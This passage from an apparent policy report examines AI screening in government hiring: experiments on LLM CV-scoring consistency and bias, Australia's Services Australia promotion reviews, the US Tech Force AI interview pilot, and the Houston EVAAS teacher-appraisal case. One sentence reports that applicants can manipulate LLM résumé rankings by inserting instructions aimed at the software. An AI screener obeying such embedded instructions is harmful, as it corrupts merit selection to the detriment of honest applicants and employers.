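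An independent body should run the trial and keep the data. PSG set the share of applicants in each group and supplied the records, although Jabarian and Henkel state that it had no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm. Such arrangements are common in research with companies, and the two researchers disclosed theirs. But a ministry that tested its own hiring would have a political interest in the result, so a university or an audit office should assign the applicants and publish the findings even if they embarrass the minister.

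A trial of a few months, or a pilot like the US federal government's test of AI interviews, could measure dropouts and interview quality. It would probably be too short to measure patronage, which often increases after a change of government. The trial should therefore run through at least one election and count appointments to exempt and temporary posts throughout.

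## Controlled tests of AI screening and scoring

An exam office should give the same answer the same mark, give better answers higher marks and ignore anything unrelated to the job. Field experiments can't easily check this, because real applicants differ in many ways at once. In a controlled test, researchers write or alter the applications, so they know what changed and whether the mark should change. Most of these tests use CVs and cover letters, which employers already give to LLMs, rather than exam scripts.

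### Marking the same CV twice

The simplest test is to submit one CV several times. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) reports such a test of two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The campaign group created ten identical job listings and ten test candidates with identical CVs, and had each candidate apply to one listing. Both platforms gave the identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. Neither platform explained much about how it scored CVs, so a rejected candidate could not have known whether the cause was their CV or chance.

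Scores can vary even more when the wording changes. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and produced five versions of each candidate's CV. These were a version in plain bullet points, a wordier one, one in continuous prose, one polished in the style of an AI, and one scrambled as text sometimes is when software reads a file. A checking program threw out any version that added or lost a relevant fact. Six small open models then scored each CV separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the candidates' scores in pairs.

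Changing only the presentation changed the result in 29 to 46 percent of these comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B was the best of the six at recognising stronger candidates, but 30 percent of its results changed. Only about 5 percent of results changed for simple keyword-matching programs, but these programs gave the stronger candidate the higher score less than half the time.

These figures probably overstate the problem for an agency using a current model. The six models are small and old, and in about a fifth of the pairs, both candidates were at the same level, so a tiny change in either score could create or break a tie. Some of the changes also corrected mistakes.

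Newer models give more consistent marks when they see exactly the same text again. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, mark the same applications four times each. On a ten-point scale, the marks for one application had an average standard deviation of half a point or less.

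Small variations still matter when many people compete for few posts. In the earlier example, 10,000 people apply for 500 posts and their scores have a standard deviation of 100. Suppose random variation in the marking has a standard deviation of 30. If the agency marked the same applications a second time, about 170 of the 500 successful candidates would lose their places. If it averaged four markings of each application, about 90 would. Human markers vary too, like the recruiters whose marks changed with the time of day, but an agency can rarely afford to have people mark 10,000 applications four times.

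A vendor could also make the software return the same mark every time, for example by storing the first one. This would satisfy an auditor who submitted a CV twice, but the stored mark would be just as accidental, and a candidate who lost marks because of an unusual layout would be no better off. Auditors should therefore submit reworded and reformatted versions of each application as well as identical copies.

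Scoring can also become inconsistent when an agency changes models. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that the "fast" and "slow" models of the same AI provider rate CVs differently. If an agency switched to the cheaper version halfway through a recruitment round, applicants before and after the change would in effect be assessed by different standards.

### Recognising the better candidate

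To test whether scores reflect ability, researchers need pairs of candidates whose relative qualifications they already know. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built such pairs from 186 real job notices. They had LLMs write a CV with exactly the qualifications that a notice required. They then removed one to three of these qualifications to make a weaker candidate, and added one to three that the notice listed as desirable to make a stronger one. Nine models compared the CVs and could choose a candidate or decline to choose.

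When two candidates differed by one qualification, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the stronger one in 82 to 93 percent of pairs. When the candidates differed by three, the same models did so in 98 or 99 percent. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, chose correctly in 50 to 59 percent of the one-qualification pairs. Most errors were refusals to choose. In software engineering jobs, for example, GPT-5 picked the weaker candidate in only about 2 percent of pairs. An agency could send the undecided cases to a human examiner, but if it required a full ranking, the model would have to guess.

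The tests also slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because real CVs are messier than artificial ones. On anonymised CVs that people had posted online, accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points. But newer models have since replaced all nine tested models, and the larger and newer ones in the test generally did better, so current models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs with equal qualifications, where the right response was to choose neither. When the CVs contained signs of race or sex, most models chose one candidate anyway in more than 10 percent of pairs. They sometimes justified the choice with an invented reason, such as better formatting when the two CVs were formatted similarly. For a candidate who wants to appeal, a false reason may be worse than none, since she could spend the whole appeal answering a false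 criticism.

Researchers have tested race more than any other irrelevant trait. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares how 14 models treated applicants with names common among Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model, favoured White names by about two percentage points. No model released since July 2024 significantly favoured White names. Some favoured Black names, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear difference. Castleman and colleagues found a similar reversal. When models had to choose between equal candidates, they picked White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no preference.

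Developers can apparently remove or even reverse a bias once people start testing for it. In a merit system, political and personal ties are also irrelevant traits. Auditors would have to test for bias based on these ties separately in each country and with each tool, because a developer is unlikely to know which details of a CV reveal them.

A good result in these tests shows that a model can recognise the qualifications listed on a CV, but not that it can predict job performance. Those qualifications may be false or may matter little in the job. Zhao and Wei warn that a model's improvement on private records of past recruitment doesn't prove better hiring or better work. The US government had the same problem with its PACE exam.

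### Software that favours AI prose

An LLM may also score an application higher because an LLM wrote it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this with 2,245 human-written CVs from before LLMs became common. They deleted the short summary at the top of each CV and had an LLM write a new one from the rest. Work history, education and skills stayed the same, so both summaries described the same person.

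A model then saw the two summaries in random order, without the rest of the CV, and chose the stronger one. The LLMs had to keep their summaries within a normal length so that the judging model would not just pick the longer text. Xu and colleagues also adjusted the results for word count, tone, grammar and how closely the summary matched the rest of the CV. Since no formula captures quality completely, they also asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs.

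The judges were three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o-mini), DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5-72B, Mistral-7B, LLaMA 3.3-70B and two very small LLaMA models. Newer models have superseded all of them. After the adjustments, five of the larger models had a self-preference of 67 to 82 percentage points. At 82 points, a model chooses its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human one 9 times. GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 consistently chose their own summaries even when the human judges thought the human-written one was better.

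Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each round, five candidates entered with two CVs each, one with the human summary and one with a summary by the judging model, and the model picked four of the ten for interview. An impartial judge would have picked two of each kind on average, but the AI versions were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was greatest in fields such as sales and accounting. But each candidate's two CVs competed against each other, and often little except style separated them. Qualifications would differ more in a real competition, so the advantage would probably be smaller.

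Two simple changes reduced the bias. One was telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. The other was combining its vote with those of the two smallest LLaMA models, which had little self-preference.

| Self-preference against human summaries (percentage points) | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction to ignore who wrote the text | 61 | 30 | 60 |
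| Majority vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |

Voting worked better, but it may make selection less accurate. The small models can outvote the large one, and if they are poor judges, they reduce the bias partly by adding random votes. An agency would need to check that the panel still chose the stronger candidates.

Pagan and colleagues provide the best evidence on models from 2026. They had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine of those models also judged the letters. When the judges saw only the letters, the highest-rated and lowest-rated models were about one point apart on a ten-point scale. When the judges also saw the CV, the highest-rated model's lead over the average fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. DeepSeek V4 Flash still showed the strongest preference for its own letters, at 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none.

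Even these small differences affected who made the shortlist. In the worst case, where the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B, which anyone can run free on a laptop, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, about two of the 25 strong candidates lost their places because of the choice of model. AI wrote all the letters, so the study doesn't show how much newer models would penalise someone who wrote her own.

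The judges mostly rewarded measurable features of style, above all how closely a letter matched the job advertisement. This may also explain why, in Privacy International's results, both platforms scored a generic CV written by ChatGPT higher than the human-written original. The ChatGPT version used the language of the job description but left out the names of employers and universities. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* that applicants can also manipulate some LLM rankings by adding instructions aimed at the software.

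Agencies could avoid much of the problem by asking for facts in fixed fields and not scoring free text. If they need a written statement, they should at least test the software on human-written and AI-written versions of the same statement.

### What written statements can still show

Before LLMs, a carefully tailored application showed that the applicant had made an effort, and able applicants were more likely to make it. Once a statement no longer contains this information, even an impartial marker cannot recover it. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this change on Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for short coding jobs. Applicants send a written proposal and a price, usually between $30 and $250. Galdin and Silbert used an LLM to measure how closely each proposal addressed the job.

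Before LLMs became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. Better-tailored proposals had taken more effort, and that effort predicted whether the applicant would complete the job. After LLMs became common, clients paid much less attention to tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted who would complete the work. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that had taken less effort tended to look more tailored.

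To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before LLMs, then removed all the information in written proposals. In this simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of applicants 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Galdin and Silbert did not observe these changes on the website, and a real application usually still contains some information. But the other details on applicants' profiles, such as their ratings, explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability, so clients had little else to judge ability by.

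Clients in the simulation relied more on price instead. A ministry can't do this, because it usually pays everyone in a grade the same. Its officials might rely on degrees, references or the opinion of someone who knows the candidate, and so give more weight to family background and connections.

This strengthens the case for in-person exams in merit systems. In a supervised room without a phone, candidates have to write their own answers, so the answers are again evidence of their ability. Chinese officials searched exam candidates for hidden papers for the same reason. If an agency uses written statements to cut 10,000 applicants to 1,000 before the exam, many of the best may never take it. An agency that can't examine everyone in person could start with a short supervised test.

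### Marking exam answers

LLMs could make such exams cheaper by marking the answers, but tests with CVs are only indirect evidence of how well LLMs would mark. Marking exams should be easier in some ways than assessing CVs, because all candidates answer the same question and the marker can follow a mark scheme. If candidates can't use AI in the exam room, they also can't gain an advantage by writing their answers with the model the examiner uses.

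But Pagan and colleagues found that preferences for certain writing styles were strongest when the models were given no CV, and an essay gives an LLM marker only prose to judge. The marker might therefore favour candidates who repeat the wording of the question or have learned to write like a chatbot, and coaches would soon teach both. Short factual answers leave less room for this.

An agency can test an LLM's marking on scripts from earlier exams. The LLM and two examiners would each mark several hundred scripts without seeing the others' marks. The agency could then compare how often the LLM disagrees with an examiner and how often the examiners disagree with each other. Agreement alone isn't enough, because human marks have faults too and an LLM can learn to copy them. The agency should also include some scripts that make the same points in different styles, and later compare both sets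 of marks with how the successful candidates perform at work.

### Reviewers who follow the software

Many employers keep a person in charge of the final decision, partly to catch the software's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people catch such mistakes when the recommendations favour one race. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates for interview. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, with work histories of similar quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants saw either no recommendations or ones the researchers had designed to be neutral, moderately biased or completely biased.

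The 528 participants chose White and non-White candidates at about equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations for well-paid jobs favoured only one of these groups, participants chose mostly candidates from that group about 90 percent of the time. Moderately biased recommendations produced similarly biased choices. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor changed their decisions in some conditions.

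The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by accepting the recommendation, and the experiment doesn't show that people would accept a clearly worse candidate because software recommended one. Participants were also members of the public working under time pressure, not trained examiners. But ministries often have to choose among candidates of similar quality, and busy officials may spend even less time on each CV. The researchers excluded from the analysis the 15 percent of original tasks in which participants picked the unqualified candidate.

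A minister who controls the recommendations may therefore not need to pressure the reviewers, who could believe they had made up their own minds. This complicates the finding that managers who often overruled a job test tended to make worse hires. Following the software is sensible if it is sound, but if someone has manipulated it, reviewers who follow it spread the favouritism and make it look like independent judgment.

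Agencies could have reviewers record their own scores before they see the software's. They could also include an occasional test case with a wrong recommendation to see whether reviewers notice. Wilson and colleagues had participants first take a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. Choices that went against stereotypes rose by up to 13 percent, but the evidence for this increase was weaker than the evidence for the effect of the recommendations.

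### An audit of a public employment agency

In a working agency, the software's search, the reviewer's judgement and the employer's demands all affect the result. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of this whole process at Barcelona Activa, a public body that finds candidates for employers on behalf of the city council. The agency doesn't appoint civil servants, but it uses a private company's software to choose among applicants. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022.

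When an employer reports a vacancy, one analyst turns its requirements into filters and keywords. The platform, TalentClue, searches the database and ranks the results. The analyst then picks a shortlist for the employer, who makes the final choice.

Analysts shortlisted 9.0 percent of women and 11.9 percent of men for full-time jobs. For jobs paying 15,000 to 24,000 euros, the rates were 7.4 and 9.5 percent, but there was no gap in the lowest-paid jobs. A simple audit would have missed these gaps, because women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference too small to be statistically significant. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce but did not appear in the data. The agency may have failed to reach them or filtered them out, or someone may have removed them from the records.

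The audit's result would also have depended on its date. The overall gap in shortlisting between men and women was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for both sexes roughly halved over the same period, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean the process became fairer.

Galdón-Clavell could not determine whether the software, the analysts or the candidates' own backgrounds caused the differences. The data did not include candidates' skills or experience. The vendor kept its matching and ranking rules secret from both the agency and the auditor. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency had no record of which keywords and filters they used or why they left anyone off a shortlist. It also did not systematically collect the results of employers' interviews.

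The missing records would make favouritism just as hard to investigate. If an analyst searched for a phrase that appeared only in a cousin's CV, the cousin would come up as an ordinary match, and an auditor would have no record of the search. The agency could fill much of this gap without the vendor's help by saving every search and requiring a short reason for each shortlisting decision. To find out why the platform ranked one candidate above another, it would still need access that the vendor had not given.

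## Governments that already use AI to recruit and promote

The auditor of Barcelona's employment agency had incomplete records and no power to change a decision. In the Australian Public Service (APS), the Merit Protection Commissioner, an independent official, can set up a committee with the power to obtain an agency's records and give the promotion to a different candidate. In 2021–22, these committees examined a large recruitment round in which online tests had replaced the selection panel, and decided in 11 cases that a better candidate had been passed over.

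### Australia's round without a panel

Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits and runs other public services, has more than 34,000 employees and often fills hundreds of posts at once. In December 2020 it advertised a range of jobs at APS 5 and APS 6, the two grades just below executive level, with the same selection criteria for all. It received about 18,000 applications. The agency wanted to hire faster and take up less of its employees' time, according to the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022), so it paid a recruitment firm to run the selection entirely online.

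Applicants took psychometric tests, filled in questionnaires and recorded video answers to set questions. They had to reach a benchmark at each stage to advance, and no panel interviewed or shortlisted them. The rating from the last stage decided whether they qualified for promotion and at which grade. The commissioner calls the techniques "AI-assisted and automated" but doesn't explain which stages used AI or how it scored the answers.

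A series of benchmarks can screen out good candidates even if each test is fairly accurate. Suppose an able candidate has a 90 percent chance of passing each of four stages. If the chances are independent, she has only a 66 percent chance of passing all four. A panel that saw all her results together could let a strong interview make up for a weak test score. The commissioner later advised agencies to think about how they combine tests, because an overall assessment based on several techniques is likely to be more accurate than one based on a single technique.

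Successful candidates entered a merit pool, whose members the agency treats as equally suitable. Agencies can fill similar vacancies from a pool for 18 months after the original advertisement, and can share it with other agencies. The tests therefore removed the panel's discretion, but managers still chose among the people in the pool. The commissioner reported no favouritism in this round, but an unranked pool makes it possible, as a pass-or-fail exam does.

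### How an employee could overturn a promotion

Under Australian law, a merit-based decision must give all eligible people a reasonable opportunity to apply and use a competitive process to compare their suitability. The comparison must be the primary consideration in the decision, and it must be based on the qualities the job genuinely requires and on candidates' capacity to achieve results in it. Since 1999, some employees who missed a promotion have been able to ask a committee to repeat the comparison.

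After the agency publishes the promotion in the weekly official gazette, employees who applied for the same job at the same location have 14 days to ask for a review. They can submit a statement with new evidence, and the agency hands over the job applications and its selection records. A committee of three independent members compares the promoted employee with those who asked for the review, and may interview them or consult more referees. If the committee decides that one of those who asked for the review has more merit, it gives that person the promotion, and the agency must comply.

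Only permanent employees at APS 5 or below can apply for a review, and only when another permanent employee has won a job no higher than APS 6, which excludes senior jobs. An applicant from outside the service has no right to a review, and neither does an employee who loses to an outsider.

From August 2021, Services Australia promoted 747 employees from the pools. The commissioner received 279 applications for review and formed 16 committees, which examined 115 of the promotions and overturned 11. Across the whole service that year, committees overturned 12 of the 269 promotions they reviewed, which means they overturned only one of the 154 from outside this round.

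The review scheme was meant to prevent nepotism and cronyism, but in this case it revealed that a selection process had passed over better candidates without any obvious favouritism. After several meetings with the commissioner, Services Australia reviewed its procedures and planned changes for later rounds. The commissioner suggested that agencies trying a new automated method could run another process alongside it to check that the best candidates were getting through.

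### Why the software's error rate is still unknown

The committees overturned almost 10 percent of the promotions they reviewed in this round. At that rate, about 70 of the 747 promotions would have been mistakes, but the 115 reviewed were not a random sample. Employees are more likely to challenge a decision if they have a strong case, which would make the error rate look too high. Other wronged employees may not have complained. In a later survey, 78 percent of the public servants who responded had not heard of the commissioner or of their right to a review, according to the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024).

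Many challenges are also tactical. In a large round, people who have won a promotion often challenge someone else's in case they lose their own. Across the service in 2021–22, 84 percent of eligible applications came from people who had already been promoted. Most of these applications lapse without a review, so the number of applications is a poor measure of how many people thought the selection was wrong.

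Timing also complicates the result. Committees judge candidates' merit as of the day they decide, so an employee who has taken a course or temporarily done a higher-grade job since the agency's decision can use that experience as evidence. Services Australia advertised the jobs in December 2020 and didn't start promoting people from the pools until the following August, so some applicants had time to improve, and the software's assessments of a few of them may have been correct at the time.

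The committees may also have found it easier to overrule a test score than a panel. A human panel that has interviewed everyone can give a committee written reasons for preferring one candidate, while a series of automated tests may leave it with little more than ratings. This is only a possible explanation, but the commissioner did stress afterwards that agencies need detailed records of how they compared candidates and a signed selection report.

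Even if all 11 reversals corrected real mistakes, AI may not have caused them. The agency had also dropped the panel, used the same criteria for different jobs and eliminated people at each benchmark. Human markers could have produced similar mistakes with the same design. The commissioner and the agency discussed the overall design, the choice of techniques and how well they measured the qualities the jobs required, but did not single out the AI.

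Later figures give another reason for caution. The Merit Protection Commissioner (2025) breaks down the reviews for 2024–25 by agency:

| Promotions reviewed | Number | Overturned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia, December 2020 round | 115 | 11 | 9.6% |
| All other reviews, 2021–22 | 154 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Services Australia, 2024–25 | 155 | 9 | 5.8% |
| Australian Taxation Office, 2024–25 | 180 | 1 | 0.6% |
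| All other agencies, 2024–25 | 20 | 1 | 5.0% |

Across the service, committees overturned 11 of 355 promotions in 2024–25, or 3 percent. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Merit in the APS* interprets this as a sign that agencies generally apply merit consistently. But nine of the 11 came from Services Australia, whose rate was about ten times the tax office's. The commissioner doesn't say whether either agency used AI in those rounds. If Services Australia had returned to human panels by then, something else about its recruitment must explain much of its high rate, and perhaps some of its earlier rate too. If it was still using automated tests, they may have contributed.

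In the year after the Services Australia case, committees again overturned 11 promotions, or 5 percent of those reviewed, and the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Annual Report 2022–23* (2023) says it is too early to call this a trend. The case is therefore good evidence that one recruitment process produced worse choices than usual, but weak evidence about AI in general.

Other Australian agencies have had mixed experiences. Of 66 that answered a survey in 2022, 15 had used AI-assisted or automated tools to recruit in the previous year, according to the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Guidance material for using AI-assisted recruitment tools*. The benefit they mentioned most often was saving time. Most of those that had stopped using the tools said the tools had not worked as intended. The guidance warns agencies that vendors sponsored much of the easily available research, and advises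 them not to reject anyone on the result of a single AI test.

### When software selects faster than people can review

Automation reduced the work of assessing 18,000 applications, but three people still had to read the records and compare the candidates for each contested promotion. The commissioner had only two employees to handle applications for promotion review, and they did much of the work by hand. When the challenges from Services Australia piled up, the agency paid for two more positions for six months, extra hours for the committee chairs, and a consultant to start work on a new case management system.

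The money helped, and the commissioner still completed 83 percent of reviews on time. But the agency was in effect paying for the review of its own decisions. There is no sign that this influenced the committees, which later overturned 11 of its promotions. A less scrupulous agency, though, could attach conditions to such help, or refuse it and let the backlog grow. Governments that automate large recruitment rounds should probably give the reviewer a separate budget that rises with the number of applicants.

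The office was under more strain two years later, in 2023–24, when it received 1,191 applications and completed only 66 percent of its promotion reviews on time. While a review is delayed, the person chosen for promotion can't be sure of the new job, and the challenger may give up.

### Australia's new rules

The old committees could give a job to a better candidate, but they had no authority over the selection process. If a test measured the wrong thing, a committee could correct the result for one applicant but could not change the test. Since April 2025, the commissioner has had to decide whether the whole selection process was based on merit. The new rules apply to jobs advertised from that month, while the committees continue to handle older cases until the end of 2026.

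Reviewers now examine the job description, the advertisement, the selection panel, any declared conflicts of interest, the interview questions, the assessment tasks and the final report. An applicant has to give reasons for believing the process was not based on merit. The commissioner can also start an audit without a complaint, which would allow checks on software before anyone knows it has gone wrong. The public-service union CPSU welcomed these powers because applicants previously had to show that they were better than the person selected.

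According to the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Regulation of merit in APS recruitment*, the consequences of a flaw depend on how much it affected the outcome. If the outcome would have been much the same without the flaw, the promotion goes ahead and the agency gets advice. If the outcome would have been different, the promotion does not take effect, and the commissioner may recommend that the agency stop using the merit pool or start again. Promotions from the same round stand if they have already taken effect. If the agency's head rejects the outcome, the commissioner reports this to the head of the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the service.

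This would be a considerable improvement for a round like the one at Services Australia. The commissioner could examine all the tests at once instead of waiting for hundreds of separate complaints. The agency also couldn't promote anyone else from the pool while a review requested by an employee was under way, according to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement, Public Service Amendment (2024 Measures No. 2) Regulations 2024* (2024). An agency would have good reason to test its software before using it if it might otherwise lose the use of a pool drawn from 18,000 applications.

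But individual employees can no longer simply ask a committee to compare them with the person promoted, and few will know enough about a scoring system to explain what was wrong with it. Once the commissioner finds that a process was merit-based, nobody else can challenge a promotion from it. The first complaint could therefore settle the matter for hundreds of people, including some with better arguments.

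Reviewers may also struggle to get information about the software. They have to consider everything that was available to the selection panel and the decision-maker, and may consider anything else the agency knew. If a contractor has never told the agency how its system scores a video, the reviewer may not be able to find out under these rules. The agency is still responsible for showing that its process was based on merit, so the commissioner could treat the missing explanation itself as a failure. The published results don't yet show whether the commissioner would do so.

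By 30 June 2025 the Merit Protection Commissioner had received two applications under the new rules, and both were ineligible. The commissioner's *Find out if a promotion decision and selection exercise has been reviewed* shows that the first two reviews were completed in October and November. They concerned jobs at the Department of Home Affairs and the tax office, and both promotions went ahead. The notices give no reasons, so a reader can't tell whether the process was sound, whether it had flaws that didn't affect the outcome, or whether software played any part.

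### AI interviews for America's Tech Force

The US federal government is testing AI interviews that leave the assessment to managers. It is trying them on applicants to Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technology specialists a year for one- or two-year terms.

In the pilot, which was due to begin in September 2026, an AI agent asks each applicant standard questions. It records and summarises the conversation, and a manager evaluates it later, according to CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say*. The government uses a platform from CodeSignal. In August, OPM had told agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside a category that requires closer risk management, FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports.

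Every applicant should get the same questions, as in an exam. But if managers read only the summaries, a mistake in a summary could decide the outcome. OPM could check for this by recording which files managers opened and having a second person assess some interviews without seeing the summaries.

Tech Force hires people outside the ordinary competition for federal jobs. It uses an authority called Schedule A, which doesn't require agencies to rate and rank applicants, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days. The exemption can make hiring much faster, but it also leaves more room for patronage.

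OPM has nonetheless tested applicants more thoroughly than the exemption requires. Federal News Network (2026) reports that before the AI pilot, candidates had to pass a technical assessment, a CV review and a screening interview. Agencies could then choose from a shared list of those who passed, and could interview them again. CodeSignal also ran the technical tests. Its *How OPM is replacing self-reported skills with technical skill assessments* presents them as an alternative to relying on degrees, years of experience and applicants' own claims. CodeSignal is describing its own product, but a coding test is very likely to be better evidence of skill than the self-assessment forms common in federal hiring.

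The list still gives agencies a wide choice. *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OPM had 1,829 qualified technology candidates ready to hire, from Tech Force and other programmes. The law doesn't require a ranking, so an agency head could pass over hundreds of them without departing from one.

About 30 technology companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, have agreed to support Tech Force and may nominate their own employees. The programme seems likely to take most of its managers from these firms, and its teams report directly to agency heads. Nominees have to resign or take unpaid leave, but the government expects they can keep deferred pay such as company shares. LawAI points out that federal conflict-of-interest rules apply to nominees and may need case-by-case decisions.

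This creates a risk of state capture more than of party patronage. A company could gain influence over an agency's technology by placing a manager there who owns its shares and may return to it. There is no evidence that this has happened, and the companies' employees may be the experts the government lacks. But an auditor couldn't tell from an AI interview why an agency chose one qualified manager over another, and would also need to know who nominated each candidate, which company's products the agency buys, and who made the final choice.

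The pilot's effect on hiring is still unknown. In November 2026, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that about 500 Tech Force engineers were at work, half the goal for the first group (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). That figure doesn't show whether the AI interviews helped managers choose better people, and many of the 500 had probably passed the earlier screening before the pilot began.

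The delays seem to have come mostly after selection, in steps that AI interviews can't shorten. By May, OPM had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. Dawn Zimmer, the chief information officer at the Department of Energy, complained of slow onboarding, and LawAI had warned that security clearances normally take two to six months or more.

The main public dispute has been about veterans' preference, which favours former members of the armed forces. Pete Waterman, who directs a federal technology programme, wrote in an August post that the preference had made hiring for Tech Force difficult, and was temporarily put on administrative leave because of it. More accurate ranking software wouldn't settle this dispute, which is about how much weight to give merit against a debt to people who served.

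### What the two cases have in common

Both governments used software early in the selection and let officials choose from an unranked group at the end. This is an odd way to protect merit, since a program that scores every candidate could also rank them with almost no extra work. Australian rules already allow a ranked merit list or a ranked merit pool, which ranks groups of candidates but not the members within each group. A narrow top group would account for chance differences in scores and still limit a manager's choice.

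Both also relied on outside companies, and neither government's public account explains how the software turns an answer into a rating or a summary. Managers mainly hoped to save time, which is a reasonable aim for an agency with 18,000 applications, but time saved is easier to measure than the quality of the people hired. There are no figures in either case on how the recruits performed or whether they had political or personal ties to those who chose them, so we can't tell from these cases whether AI reduced or increased patronage.

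Australia discovered the problem because employees objected to particular promotions and a committee had the power to review them. Many other applicants in the same round took the same tests but had no right to ask for a review, because they came from outside the public service or lost to people who did.

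## Software that appraises officials, and tests of political loyalty

An official who passed a fair exam can still come under political pressure if the government controls promotion, transfer and dismissal. Britain's colonial governors, for example, collected less revenue when the minister in charge of their careers was a friend. Appraisal software could reduce such favouritism if it scored officials on their work and let them check the result. It could also extend political pressure to a whole ministry, because a program can assess every official on whatever criterion the government chooses.

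### A score that Houston's teachers could not check

The best-documented legal dispute over such software concerns teachers in Houston, Texas. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the school district began a new appraisal system in the 2011–12 school year. It rated teachers on their classroom practice, their professional conduct and their pupils' performance. Wherever possible, it measured pupils' performance with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. Pupils' performance counted for half of a teacher's overall rating from 2012 to 2014.

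Raw test results are a poor measure of teaching because some classes start the year far ahead of others. A value-added model predicts how much a teacher's pupils should improve and attributes any difference from that prediction to the teacher. EVAAS subtracted the statewide average growth for the same grade or course from the growth in the pupils' test scores, then divided the difference by its standard error to allow for chance. A score of 2 or more was "well above" expectations, one between −1 and 1 showed no detectable difference, and one below −2 was "well below".

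Suppose two teachers' classes both fall 3 points short of expected growth. The standard error is 1.4 points for the first teacher and 1.6 for the second, perhaps because the second has fewer pupils. Dividing the shortfall by the standard error gives results of about −2.1 and −1.9, so the first teacher is rated "well below" and the second only "below". Accounting for uncertainty makes sense, since the evidence against the second teacher is weaker. But a sharp cutoff at −2 turns a tiny difference into a different rating, and an expert for the teachers pointed out that −2.01 and −1.99 are practically the same.

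Teachers could lose their jobs over the cutoff. The district treated those who scored −2 or lower as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of them. It also judged principals on whether the district met this goal. Between 20 and 25 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective left in each of the three years from 2011 to 2014. The district denied that it dismissed anyone on the score alone, but it had sent four teachers letters citing low value-added scores as a reason for ending their contracts.

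A teacher who suspected a mistake had no way to find it. SAS treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so. It gave teachers a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them, but admitted that no teacher could use these to reproduce a score. Even the teachers' expert, who saw much more of the code, failed to reproduce the scores.

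Correcting a known mistake was also difficult. The model compared teachers with one another, so a correction for one teacher could have changed everyone else's score, and the district would have had to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis. A teacher would therefore have needed data on all the others to be sure her own score was right.

### What the court decided

The teachers' union and nine teachers sued, and the district asked the court to rule in its favour without a trial. In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith refused to do so on only one claim, that the district had denied teachers procedural due process. This is the constitutional right to a fair hearing before the state takes away a person's property, which can include a job under contract. Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed over drug tests. The controllers could not have their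 urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. Smith agreed that teachers likewise needed a chance to check the accuracy of their scores.

He did not order SAS to publish its code. If a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". An agency that buys such software may therefore have to choose between keeping the vendor's code secret and using the scores to dismiss people.

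The district won on every other claim. The teachers had argued that EVAAS was too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them, but Smith held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" with only marginal results. One of the teachers' experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. The ruling protected teachers' ability to challenge their scores but largely left it to the employer to decide whether the scores measured teaching well.

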